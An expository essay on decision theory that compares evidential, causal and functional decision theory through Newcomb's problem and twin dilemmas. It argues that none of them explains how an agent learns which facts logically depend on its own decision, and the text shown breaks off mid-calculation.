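# How an agent could learn which facts logically depend on its own decision

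## Predictors, copies and the beliefs an agent needs about them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result from its choice. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability if the agent takes that option, and adds up the products. It then picks the option with the largest total. Philosophers mostly accept this rule but disagree about how to interpret "if the agent takes that option", and in particular about which facts the agent should let vary as it compares its options.

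For most choices the dispute makes no difference. When someone decides whether to carry an umbrella, the only relevant things that vary with the decision are its effects. The dispute matters when something matches the agent's choice without being caused by it, such as a prediction by someone who has studied the agent, or the choice of a copy running the same reasoning in another room. Under some decision theories, the agent should take such matches into account, so it needs to know what matches its choice and how reliably. There is no accepted method for working this out.

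### Newcomb's problem and the psychological twin

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. An agent stands before a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box.

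In the other case the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. (Dollars here stand for units of utility, so risk aversion plays no part.)

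One table serves for both.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing, or twin cooperates | Predictor expected two-boxing, or twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes, or cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes, or defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In his version, to defect is to take a visible thousand dollars, and each prisoner gets a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand alone. Newcomb's agent is in the same position, with a predictor in place of the other prisoner. A good way to predict whether someone will take the thousand is to put a replica of that person in a replica of the situation and watch. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of beads on an abacus. The other prisoner, who faces the same choice,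 already serves as a replica, though often a poor one. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect it. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reports the objection that Lewis overlooked differences in what the agents in the two problems know, but the payoffs match whether or not that objection succeeds.

### Good news and good effects

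Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as a piece of evidence. It ranks each act *a* by

E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

which is the expected value V of the outcome, given that the agent does *a* and has observed *x*. The vertical bar is the ordinary "given that" of probability theory. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, puts the rule in plain English: act so that you would be glad to hear the news that you had acted that way. To learn that one has left the thousand behind is very good news, since the predictor has then almost certainly filled the opaque box. To learn that one has cooperated is good news about the twin. So the evidential agent one-boxes and cooperates.

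Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. It ranks acts by

E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

where "do" is an operation from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the act to *a* as if by an outside hand, recalculates everything causally downstream of the act, and leaves the rest alone. The contents of the box are not downstream. Write *b* for the agent's probability that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × b, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, and this holds for every value of *b*. The causal agent takes both boxes, and for the same reason it defects against its twin.

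Causal decision theorists know that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they usually reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. They can grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand and still hold that the act of one-boxing is a mistake.

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that the two recommendations rest on different assumptions about the Bayes net (a diagram of which variables depend probabilistically on which) that links the choice to the prediction. If they are right, the two sides disagree partly about how the situation is structured, not only about what it is rational to do.

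### Two calculators doing the same sum

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, starts from a different idea of what the agent is choosing. They illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. An observer who sees one show 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, though not certain, since a cosmic ray may have struck a circuit or the observer may have misread the display. This inference does not require either calculator to affect the other.

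Two calculators would agree on a sum even if they sat at opposite ends of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens, with each species having discovered arithmetic independently. They would agree because both compute the same sum. Their agreement therefore doesn't require a common cause, such as the history of engineering shared by all calculators on Earth.

A logical fact is one that mathematics or a program's code settles by itself, such as 6288 + 1048 = 7336. Someone can know everything relevant about the physical world and still not know a logical fact. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's essay on a forerunner of FDT, describes two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows the exact starting state of each machine but has not done the multiplication cannot say what either will display. Uncertainty about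 the output of a known computation is called logical uncertainty.

Ordinary causal diagrams handle this case badly. Once an observer has seen all the causes of two events, and none of their joint effects, a standard diagram implies that any remaining uncertainty about one event is unrelated to uncertainty about the other. But the machines on Mars and Venus will very probably show the same answer, so uncertainty about one is related to uncertainty about the other. Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the answer to the multiplication, with an influence on both machines.

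Each display depends logically on the sum, meaning that it varies with the output of a computation even if the agent's act does not cause the variation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "subjunctive dependence" and distinguish it from coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the Parisian buyer had picked a green one. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else.

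Now put a decision procedure in the place of the sum. The twins are two bodies running one procedure. The predictor does not literally run it, but she has an accurate model of it in her head, which is nearly as good. An FDT agent therefore asks what would follow if its procedure returned this answer or that one, wherever anything computes it:

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's procedure given its probabilities P, its observations x, and a graph G of what depends on what. The theory takes this graph as an input. The "do" works as it does in CDT, except that it sets a logical fact instead of a bodily movement. If the agent sets the output to "one-box", its body takes one box and the probability that the box is full becomes 0.99, compared with 0.01 if it sets the output to "two-box". So the agent one-boxes. With the twin, setting the output to "cooperate"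 makes both players cooperate, so the agent cooperates.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the difference between causal and functional decision theory with twins that have identical source code. The agent knows that the code compiles to the same policy in both players, but it can find out what that policy does only by deciding. A causal decision theorist imagines the code compiling differently only in the agent's own machine, which leaves the twin's policy unchanged, while a functional decision theorist imagines it compiling differently everywhere, which changes the twin's policy too.

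Defenders of two-boxing appeal to dominance, since taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one if the contents of the box are held fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this means imagining a different act while the function that produces both the act and the prediction keeps its old output. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum stays at 7336. I doubt that this would persuade a committed causal decision theorist.

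Lewis says he would take the thousand no matter how certain he was that his partner would decide as he did, because his own choice would not change his partner's.

EDT and FDT agree in both of these cases but disagree in others, such as the smoking lesion, where an act and an illness merely share a cause.

### How much dependence is enough

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an agent who follows EDT or FDT does this sum:

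One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares give these figures for their FDT agent. For their EDT agent, which makes the same calculation, they give $999,000 for one-boxing, evidently by mistake.

One-boxing can still come out ahead if the predictor is far less accurate than this. Suppose she is right with probability *a*, whichever choice the agent makes. The expected payoff is then $1,000,000 × *a* for one-boxing and $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *a* for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever *a* is above 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

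The twin case needs two numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *q* the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth

$1,000,000 × p

and defecting is worth

$1,001,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q) = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000.

Cooperation therefore wins when p − q is greater than 0.001. Newcomb's predictor fits the same formula, with p = a and q = 1 − a, since a two-boxer finds the million only when the predictor has made a mistake. Lewis reached 0.5005 slightly differently. He averaged the agent's confidence that the prediction is right if the agent takes the thousand with its confidence that the prediction is right if the agent doesn't, which allowed for a predictor who predicts one kind of chooser better than the other.

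The meanings of *p* and *q* depend on the theory. For an evidential decision theorist, they are conditional probabilities. For a functional decision theorist, they are the probabilities that result from setting the procedure's output one way and then the other. A causal decision theorist holds the twin's choice fixed, so *p* equals *q* and defecting pays $1,000 more than cooperating against any twin.

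Because only the gap between the two numbers matters, a twin's general tendency to cooperate is no reason for the agent to cooperate. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives an example in which two players' decisions are "80% correlated", so that when the agent cooperates its opponent does so with probability 0.8. This makes *p* 0.8. The natural reading puts *q* at 0.2, which makes cooperation worth $800,000 and defection $201,000. But if the opponent cooperates 80% of the time whatever the agent does, *q* is also 0.8, and defection is worth $801,000 against $800,000 for cooperation. An agent that had only ever cooperated could not tell these two opponents apart by their behaviour.

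The lopsided payoffs are also a large part of why the threshold is low. In general p − q has to exceed the ratio of the sure gain to the large prize, and in the standard story the prize is a thousand times bigger. If the million is cut to $2,000 and the thousand stays the same, the threshold rises to one half. Against a twin who matches the agent's choice 80% of the time, whichever choice that is, the gap is 0.6 and cooperation is still better. Against one who matches it 70% of the time, the gap is 0.4 and the agent should defect, so a rough sense that the twin is "similar" is not enough to choose well with these payoffs.

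So the decision depends on a belief about dependence, and in all these examples the agent is given that belief. Nozick describes a being that has never, as far as the chooser knows, predicted the chooser wrongly, and that has often been right about similar people. Yudkowsky has the chooser watch a thousand games in which the predictor makes no errors. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the twins that they reason alike, and the 80% is also stipulated.

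An agent outside a thought experiment may have no such help. To get the numbers that EDT needs, MacDermott and colleagues suggest watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they choose and what they receive. This is sound advice where such agents exist, but the agent must first judge which of them are similar enough, and that is a large part of what it wanted to find out. An agent meeting its first predictor, or its first imperfect copy, has no record to consult. It may know a fair amount about its own code and something about how the other party works, but it still needs a way to get *p* and *q* from that knowledge.

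## Why the formal theories do not say where the beliefs come from

EDT, CDT and FDT are rules for getting from beliefs and values to a choice. None of them supplies the beliefs, so an agent that needs *p* and *q* has to get them from somewhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares put the three theories into a common format that makes this easy to see. The agent has a model of the world. For each available act, it alters the model to represent what would happen if it took that act, and it then takes the act whose altered model has the highest expected utility. The agent uses the altered models to choose and need not believe them. The theories differ only in what the model has to contain and how the agent alters it.

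An evidential agent's model is a probability distribution, while a causal agent also needs a graph of what causes what. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the evidential formula doesn't specify how the agent arrives at a consistent distribution, and they leave the building of causal graphs to Pearl's book *Causality* (2000). Leaving this work to others is reasonable if someone has done it, but there is no accepted account of how to build the graph that FDT needs.

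### The "true" operator

A functional agent's probability distribution has to cover logical facts as well as physical ones. It includes a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, which should have most of its probability on 7336, and a variable for the output of the agent's own decision function on its present inputs. The second variable looks circular, because those inputs include the model that contains it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent can have a name for a value without knowing the value, and that a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

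With such a distribution in hand, they would like to use an operator called "true". It would take a logical sentence and update the agent's probabilities to describe a scenario in which the sentence holds. They illustrate it with two unproved conjectures in number theory. The expression

P(Riemann | true(¬TPC))

would be the agent's probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false. An agent equipped with this operator could choose the act *a* that maximises

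E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

and would need no graph, since the operator would already settle which predictions and copies change along with the output.

Unfortunately, nobody has a satisfactory definition of this operator. Ordinary conditional probability is the obvious candidate. The probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

but a deterministic function has only one output on a given input. If that output is "one-box", then "the function returns two-box" is false in the way that 6288 + 1048 = 3159 is false. Its probability is zero for anyone who has worked it out, and the formula divides by zero. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider making the agent artificially uncertain about what it will do, which removes the zero, but they find this unsatisfactory. Some functional decision theorists still hope for a way to condition on false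 logical sentences, which would give an evidential version of the theory.

Deduction does no better, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. Anyone who can prove that the function returns "one-box" can therefore prove both that the opaque box would be full if the function returned "two-box" and that the box would be empty. Yet some counterpossibles (conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible) seem more sensible than others. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example of P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think the claim is false. It seems right that Internet encryption would fail if the claim were true, and this would still seem right after someone proved the claim false. Formal logic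 alone gives no reason to prefer that conditional to its opposite.

An agent's decision function *d* could not have returned anything else, but the agent could have run a different function. One might therefore try to avoid counterpossibles by having the agent work out how it would fare with each of a list of other functions, then copy the choice of the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this variant FDT′ and argue that it still requires counterpossibles. Newcomb's predictor has made a prediction about *d*. To keep the prediction in line with the act, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts *d* does so as though *d* behaved like its substitute, which is a counterpossible.

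### Equation (4) and its graph

Yudkowsky and Soares get round the missing operator by asking for more input. Equation (4) in their paper, the official statement of the theory, tells the agent to pick the act *a* that maximises the expression already given for FDT,

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

in which "do" takes the place of "true" and somebody has to supply the graph G. Inside the expression, FDT(P, G, x) is only the name of a variable in the agent's model. If the agent's observations change from x to y, it intervenes on a different variable, FDT(P, G, y). The graph G records how a change in one variable affects the others, whether the connection is causal, logical or mathematical.

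In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function's output to the agent's act and to the predictor's forecast, from the forecast to the box, and from the act and the box to the payoff. Deleting only the arrow from the function's output to the forecast makes the probability that the box is full the same for every output the agent considers. Two-boxing then comes out $1,000 ahead, so an agent that follows equation (4) takes both boxes. The advice to one-box therefore depends on that arrow, and nothing in the equation determines whether the graph should include it.

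A predictor's accuracy doesn't determine whether her forecast depends on the agent's decision. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes a predictor who goes only by eye colour. Suppose she predicts that blue-eyed people will take both boxes, and 99% of them do. Her forecasts for them are then as accurate as those of the predictor in the original Newcomb problem. But they don't depend on what the agent's function returns, so a blue-eyed FDT agent who knows her method takes both boxes. The agent has to know how the forecast was made to choose correctly, and here it knows because the example includes that information.

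The two possible mistakes about this arrow have very different costs. With the standard payoffs, an agent that leaves out a genuine arrow two-boxes, and can expect $11,000 where it could have expected $990,000. An agent that draws an arrow to the eye-colour predictor one-boxes and forgoes $1,000. If an agent gives probability *r* to the arrow's being genuine and averages over the two graphs, it should one-box whenever

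$979,000 × r > $1,000 × (1 − r)

which holds for any *r* above about 0.001. Cut the million to $2,000 and *r* has to exceed about 0.51. So the usual stories make the gap in the theory look less serious than it is. With a million dollars at stake, the faintest suspicion of dependence is enough to produce the answer that functional decision theorists want.

Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that an FDT agent imagines changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend" on its output, but they set aside how it does this. They concede that their equation (4) has shakier philosophical foundations than the causal version. Pearl explained how to deduce causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody had given a comparable account of other kinds of dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory", and they are not sure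 that anyone can solve it satisfactorily within Pearl's framework.

A comparison of decision rules can reasonably set aside where an agent's beliefs come from. Yudkowsky and Soares test their agents only in situations that the agents model accurately, since an agent who mistakes chess for checkers reveals little about her skill at making decisions. But this means the higher winnings they report for FDT apply only to an agent that already has the right graph.

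### The same assumption in related theories

The gap predates FDT. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent considers what would follow if its source code S, given input X, returned one string rather than another. Any program that calls S would receive that string. The choice also affects programs that call a different subroutine that returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of it. Working out these consequences involves logical uncertainty, and Dai describes how to handle it as an open problem. In the meantime, he assumes the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies beliefs about the likely consequences of each output.

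One of Dai's examples shows how much this subroutine has to do. If a coin lands heads, the agent can choose to pay $100. If it lands tails, the agent receives $10,000 provided that a predictor expects it to pay on heads. Let m₁ be the probability that the predictor expects payment if the agent's code pays on heads, and m₀ the probability if it doesn't. Paying costs $100 when the coin lands heads, and it raises the expected winnings on tails by $10,000 × (m₁ − m₀). So the agent should pay if m₁ − m₀ is greater than 0.01. The agent has to examine the predictor's code to estimate m₁ and m₀, and Dai assumes that its mathematical intuition will produce estimates that are far enough apart.

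Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, whose diagrams have extra nodes for the outputs of computations, needs the same kind of help. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) quotes the rule for using such a diagram. The agent treats its choice as settling every instance of its own computation and "all instantiations of other computations dependent on that logical computation". The difficulty is working out which computations are dependent. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, an agent that already knows some of the descendants of its output in the "logical causal graph" recomputes what they would have been under a different output. This doesn't explain how an agent could find the descendants in the first place.

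Soares and Fallenstein explain in more detail why such a graph is hard to build. They note that CDT has a milder version of the problem. A detailed enough description of the world contains transistors or neurons but no single item called "the agent's action", so somebody has to decide which of them to group together as that action. This becomes difficult if, for instance, the agent has spread itself over several machines. To build a logical graph, the agent has to do this and also separate algorithms from the physical processes that run them. It has to recognise that an opponent runs the same algorithm even if the opponent's code is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured.

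Finding every exact copy of the agent's algorithm still wouldn't be enough. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The right graph seems to have two arrows into the opponent's action, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a source of randomness. This opponent's algorithm refers to the agent's, but other algorithms correlate with it without referring to it, and some agents act on imperfect models of it. When the agent supposes that its own algorithm returns *a*, it needs a rule for how much that supposition should affect these other algorithms, and Soares and Fallenstein know of none.

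Levinstein and Soares first state FDT without a graph. Their agent has "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies what the world would be like given each output the agent's algorithm might produce. The agent assigns probabilities to these hypotheses, so it can be unsure about what depends on what. But it needs the hypotheses and their probabilities before it can choose. Levinstein and Soares leave the theories of counterpossibles and of similarity between algorithms to future work because, they say, it is clear what the hypotheses should be in all the problems they discuss.

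What makes a prediction depend on the agent's decision procedure is less clear than they suggest. In one of their problems, Death tries to be in the same city as the agent, and may consult an appointment book that lists where the agent will be. They hold that if the agent thinks the book is reliable, then in the agent's view the book's contents depend on its decision procedure. The eye-colour predictor is also reliable, at least about blue-eyed people, but they deny that her forecasts depend on the agent's decision procedure. Both verdicts are plausible, but reliability cannot distinguish the two cases, and a theory of dependence would have to identify what does.

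### An epistemic problem

MacDermott and colleagues reach the same verdict in a different formalism. Their "mechanised" graphs give each variable a second node, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to whatever feeds into it. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. An FDT agent picks the rule d̃ that maximises

E(U | do(D̃ = d̃))

where U is utility and D̃ is the node for the rule, in a graph whose arrows follow logical as well as physical dependence.

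MacDermott and colleagues then ask how an agent could obtain the model that each theory requires. An evidential agent can watch others. A causal agent can, in principle, run a randomised trial by finding sufficiently similar agents facing the same problem, assigning each of them an act at random, and recording what they receive. The assignments have to come from outside the system, so that no predictor could have foreseen them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest no procedure for a functional agent. They write that FDT "has an epistemic problem" because nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how such an agent could find out what it needs to know.

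They instead recommend an evidential theory that conditions on the decision rule. It needs only observational data, and they think it differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined. Whether it is good enough depends on whether correlation can substitute for logical dependence.

Experiments can solve part of the problem. If experimenters assign whole decision rules to agents at random before a predictor examines them, the trial will show how the predictor's forecasts respond to the rules. For Newcomb's predictor, this is what an FDT agent wants to know. The method fails for the twins, because changing the policy in one machine doesn't change the policy of the twin in the other room.

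### What causal discovery has to work with

Methods of causal discovery infer a causal graph from data. Suppose a gardener records every morning whether it rained overnight, whether the sprinkler ran, and whether the lawn is wet. Over several hundred mornings, rain and the sprinkler are independent. But among only the mornings when the lawn is wet, they are related, because if it didn't rain, the sprinkler probably ran. This pattern suggests arrows from rain and from the sprinkler to the wetness of the lawn.

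Other patterns fit several graphs. If A and B are correlated but become independent once the gardener takes C into account, C may cause both of them, or A may affect B through C. The gardener can tell these two apart with an experiment, by changing A by hand and seeing whether B changes.

The gardener relies on repeated observations, variation in what she observes, facts about which variables are independent given which others, and sometimes the power to intervene. The output of a deterministic program on a fixed input provides none of these. An agent that runs the program a thousand times gets the same output each time, so it still has only one data point.

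Because the output never varies, it cannot vary together with anything else. Let X be the output, which always equals *c*, and let Y be any other quantity. The covariance of X and Y is

E(XY) − E(X)E(Y) = cE(Y) − cE(Y) = 0

and in fact X is statistically independent of everything. Suppose two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, add 6288 and 1048 over and over again. The data will show no relation between the sum and either display. They will show no relation between the two displays either, because the only variation comes from malfunctions, and a cosmic ray that strikes the machine in Paris doesn't strike the one in Tokyo. The standard illustration of logical dependence would look like independence to a causal discovery method.

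If the sums change from one trial to the next, the calculators' displays are correlated again, but the keys people press fully explain this. Once the method accounts for which sum each machine is working on, each display is constant again and the method can find no dependence. An agent faces a further difficulty, because the output of its decision function on another input is a different logical fact. How a predictor responded to the agent's choice in last year's problem is evidence about this year's only if the two problems are alike in the right respects, and the agent would need some way to judge that.

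Conditional independence does not help either, since a constant is independent of everything else whatever one conditions on. The agent could instead look for structure in its own uncertainty. Before it has done the sum, it may think that the two displays will probably match, and that once it knew the answer, seeing one display would give it no further information about the other. Some proposals for building a logical graph start from opinions of this kind. But these probabilities come from the agent's reasoning rather than from a record of what happened, so the graph can be no better than the agent's way of assigning them.

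The remaining option is intervention, but it faces an obstacle in principle. A technician can rewire the calculator in Paris to show 3159, but it then no longer computes the sum, and the one in Tokyo still shows 7336. A programmer can edit an agent's code so that it defects, but the machine then runs a different function, and the original function's output is unchanged. If she also edits the twin's code, both will defect, but only because she had already decided that the twin should change too, when whether it would change was what she was trying to find out.

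MacDermott and colleagues observe that a causal model has to specify, for each variable, both how to measure it and how to intervene on it. Anyone can measure a program's output by running the program. But an experimenter has no way to carry out the intervention that FDT calls for, in which the code compiles differently everywhere at once.

### Noticing that one is being predicted

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by pointing to what people can already do. Mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either the claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also have some ability to notice when others are predicting them and to think about how their actions bear on those predictions. An FDT agent may not need to evaluate every counterpossible. It has to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if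 the agent's own output were different, which may be easier. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical", and that the human brain shows that reasonable heuristics exist.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks FDT demands something no reasoner could approximate, but it is weaker evidence that people detect logical dependence itself. A poker player who suspects that her opponent can read her is usually relying on ordinary causal knowledge, such as that he has played against her for years and is watching her face. That knowledge may be enough to identify a predictor, but it is little help in judging whether a stranger reasons as she does.

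Measuring how well people judge dependence is also hard, because scoring their judgements would require the right answers, which the missing theory would supply. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to common experience and offer no measurements. Agreement is no measure of accuracy either, since people in Newcomb's problem know exactly how reliable the predictor is and still disagree about whether to treat her forecast as depending on their choice.

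The comparison with mathematicians is closer, because an agent that is still deliberating doesn't know its own output, just as they don't know whether an open conjecture is true. But a mathematician who supposes the conjecture is false usually wants to know what she can prove from that, whereas the agent wants to know what would happen under each option, including those it will reject. If it assumes that it takes an option it will in fact reject, the assumption is false, and a proof from it can reach any conclusion.

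A few years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein had been less confident that the difficulty was only technical. They asked which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic algorithm returned something other than what it does return, and how that failure would affect other algorithms. They were not sure that these questions were meaningful or could be answered satisfactorily. People's skill at spotting predictors doesn't resolve either doubt, because a rule of thumb can work well among familiar people without approximating any general truth about which facts depend on which.

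## Assigning probabilities to what one's own program will output

An agent's code and inputs determine what its decision function will output, but while the agent deliberates, it has not yet worked out what that output is. EDT ranks acts by probabilities conditional on the output, and an FDT agent's distribution has to include a variable for it. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty about any program, including the agent's own.

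### Logical omniscience

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts logical uncertainty, such as not knowing whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, with ordinary uncertainty, such as not knowing how a coin landed. Thinking for longer is enough to work out the digit, but learning how the coin landed requires looking at it.

Probability theory handles the coin well and the digit badly. One of its laws says that if A implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Given the axioms of arithmetic, "1 + 1 = 2" then implies that the digit is a 7, because a provable truth follows from anything. So

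1 = P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(the digit is a 7)

and anyone who obeys the law must be certain of the digit. If the digit is something else, the same argument makes the probability 0. An agent that obeys the laws of probability is therefore logically omniscient. It is certain of every provable truth, including the output of every program that halts, and so of its own choice before it has made it.

A standard argument for obeying these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But someone who gives the digit a 10% chance of being a 7 will sell a bet for 10 cents that pays $1 if it is. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 7 is sure to make 90 cents. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that avoiding every Dutch book is an implausibly strong standard, since the bookmaker only needs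 to know one logical fact that the agent doesn't.

Philosophers have tried to relax the laws of probability. Ian Hacking, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), asked only that an agent's probabilities respect the implications it knows about. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), treated "this theory implies that evidence" as a separate sentence that an agent could doubt at first and learn later. He wanted to explain how a known fact can support a new theory, as an oddity in Mercury's orbit supported general relativity. Haim Gaifman, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), required coherence only within the limited set of sentences the agent is considering.

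All three allow an agent to be unsure about a digit of π, but they don't specify how unsure it should be. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the law until someone finds a proof leaves open which probabilities to use in the meantime. One in ten is the obvious probability that a far-off digit of π has a particular value, but there is no obvious figure for "my function returns 'one-box'". Some constraints still apply. For example, the function can't return both answers, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1 even before the agent knows what it will return.

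### A program that cannot run itself first

Running a program is the surest way to find out what it returns, but an agent's decision procedure can't run itself in full and then use the result. Suppose the procedure takes T steps, including a complete run of itself on the same input. The inner run also takes T steps, and the procedure needs at least one more step to act on the result. T would then have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible for a finite number. A program written this way never finishes, because each copy starts another.

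The same trouble arises when the program belongs to someone else who is simulating the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, attributes it to the agent being smaller than its world. Its character Alexei plays a video game from outside, can hold the entire game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside her environment and is smaller than it, so she can't hold an exact model of it. Such a model would also have to include Emmy and everything she is thinking.

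An agent can still make good guesses about its own output. Someone offered a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill can predict which she will take without simulating her own brain. But good guesses about oneself create other problems.

### Forecasts that refute themselves

An agent's choice can depend on what the agent expects to choose, whereas a digit of π is the same whatever anyone believes about it. Consider a program that returns A if it gives A a probability below one half, and returns B otherwise. If it assigns 90% probability to A, it returns B, and if it assigns 90% to B, it returns A, so every confident forecast it makes of its own output is wrong.

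Ordinary causal reasoning can put an agent in this position. In the Damascus problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares set it up, Death predicts perfectly which city the agent will be in and waits there. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. Their causal agent, Carl, gives probability *c* to his staying in Damascus. He knows how good Death's predictions are, so he also gives probability *c* to Death's being there. CDT tells him to hold Death's location fixed while he compares his options:

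Staying: $1,000,000 × (1 − c)

Fleeing: $1,000,000 × c − $1,000

Staying looks better when *c* is below 0.5005, and fleeing looks better when *c* is above that. So if Carl expects to stay, he decides to flee. If he then notices that he will flee and updates his forecast, he decides to stay.

Carl can keep a forecast he has reason to disbelieve, give up after some number of rounds, or go on revising until he dies. A better option is to choose by a process that Death can predict but he can't. James Joyce endorses such a procedure in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012). It leaves Carl with *c* equal to exactly 0.5005, where the two cities look equally good to him and his forecast gives him no reason to change it.

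Yudkowsky and Soares think a stable forecast doesn't make Carl's choice a good one. He still flees about half the time and pays $1,000 for nothing. He also acts as though he had an even chance of survival, when he knows he has none. He would refuse to buy a truly random coin for $1, even though it would let him escape Death half the time, because his calculations show no benefit. Their functional agent, Fiona, stays in Damascus whatever she predicts she will do, because in her graph what Death has written in the appointment book changes with her decision. She avoids Carl's instability only because someone has given her that graph.

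### Certainty about one's own act

An ordinary evidential agent that is certain of what it will do faces the same division by zero that blocks a "true" operator. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with Eve, an evidential agent who considers only acts to which she gives nonzero probability. If she is certain that she will take one box in Newcomb's problem, she can't evaluate taking two, so she takes one and her forecast is correct. Her forecast is also correct if she is certain that she will take two, because she then can't evaluate taking one.

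They credit the point to Wolfgang Spohn, who made it in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977). Extreme enough priors about her own acts can make Eve do anything, regardless of what she knows about the world. If she is certain that she will pick up $1 rather than $100, she picks up $1. *Embedded Agency* describes the same division by zero for an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and knows its own behaviour. Agents that choose by searching for proofs run into a related failure from Löb's theorem, a result about provability.

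Yudkowsky and Soares built their Cosmic Ray Problem to test the natural reply that nobody should be certain of what they will do, because a cosmic ray could always strike their brain and make them do something else. Eve may take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if it does, she needs a hospital check-up that costs $1,000. If Eve almost always takes the $1, she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck. Taking the $100 therefore looks to her like a loss of $900, so she takes the $1.

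How sure of herself does Eve have to be for this to happen? Suppose that the chance of a ray is one in a million, and that she gives probability *c* to being disposed to take the $100. By Bayes' theorem,

P(ray | takes $100) = (1 − c) × 0.000001 / [(1 − c) × 0.000001 + c × 0.999999]

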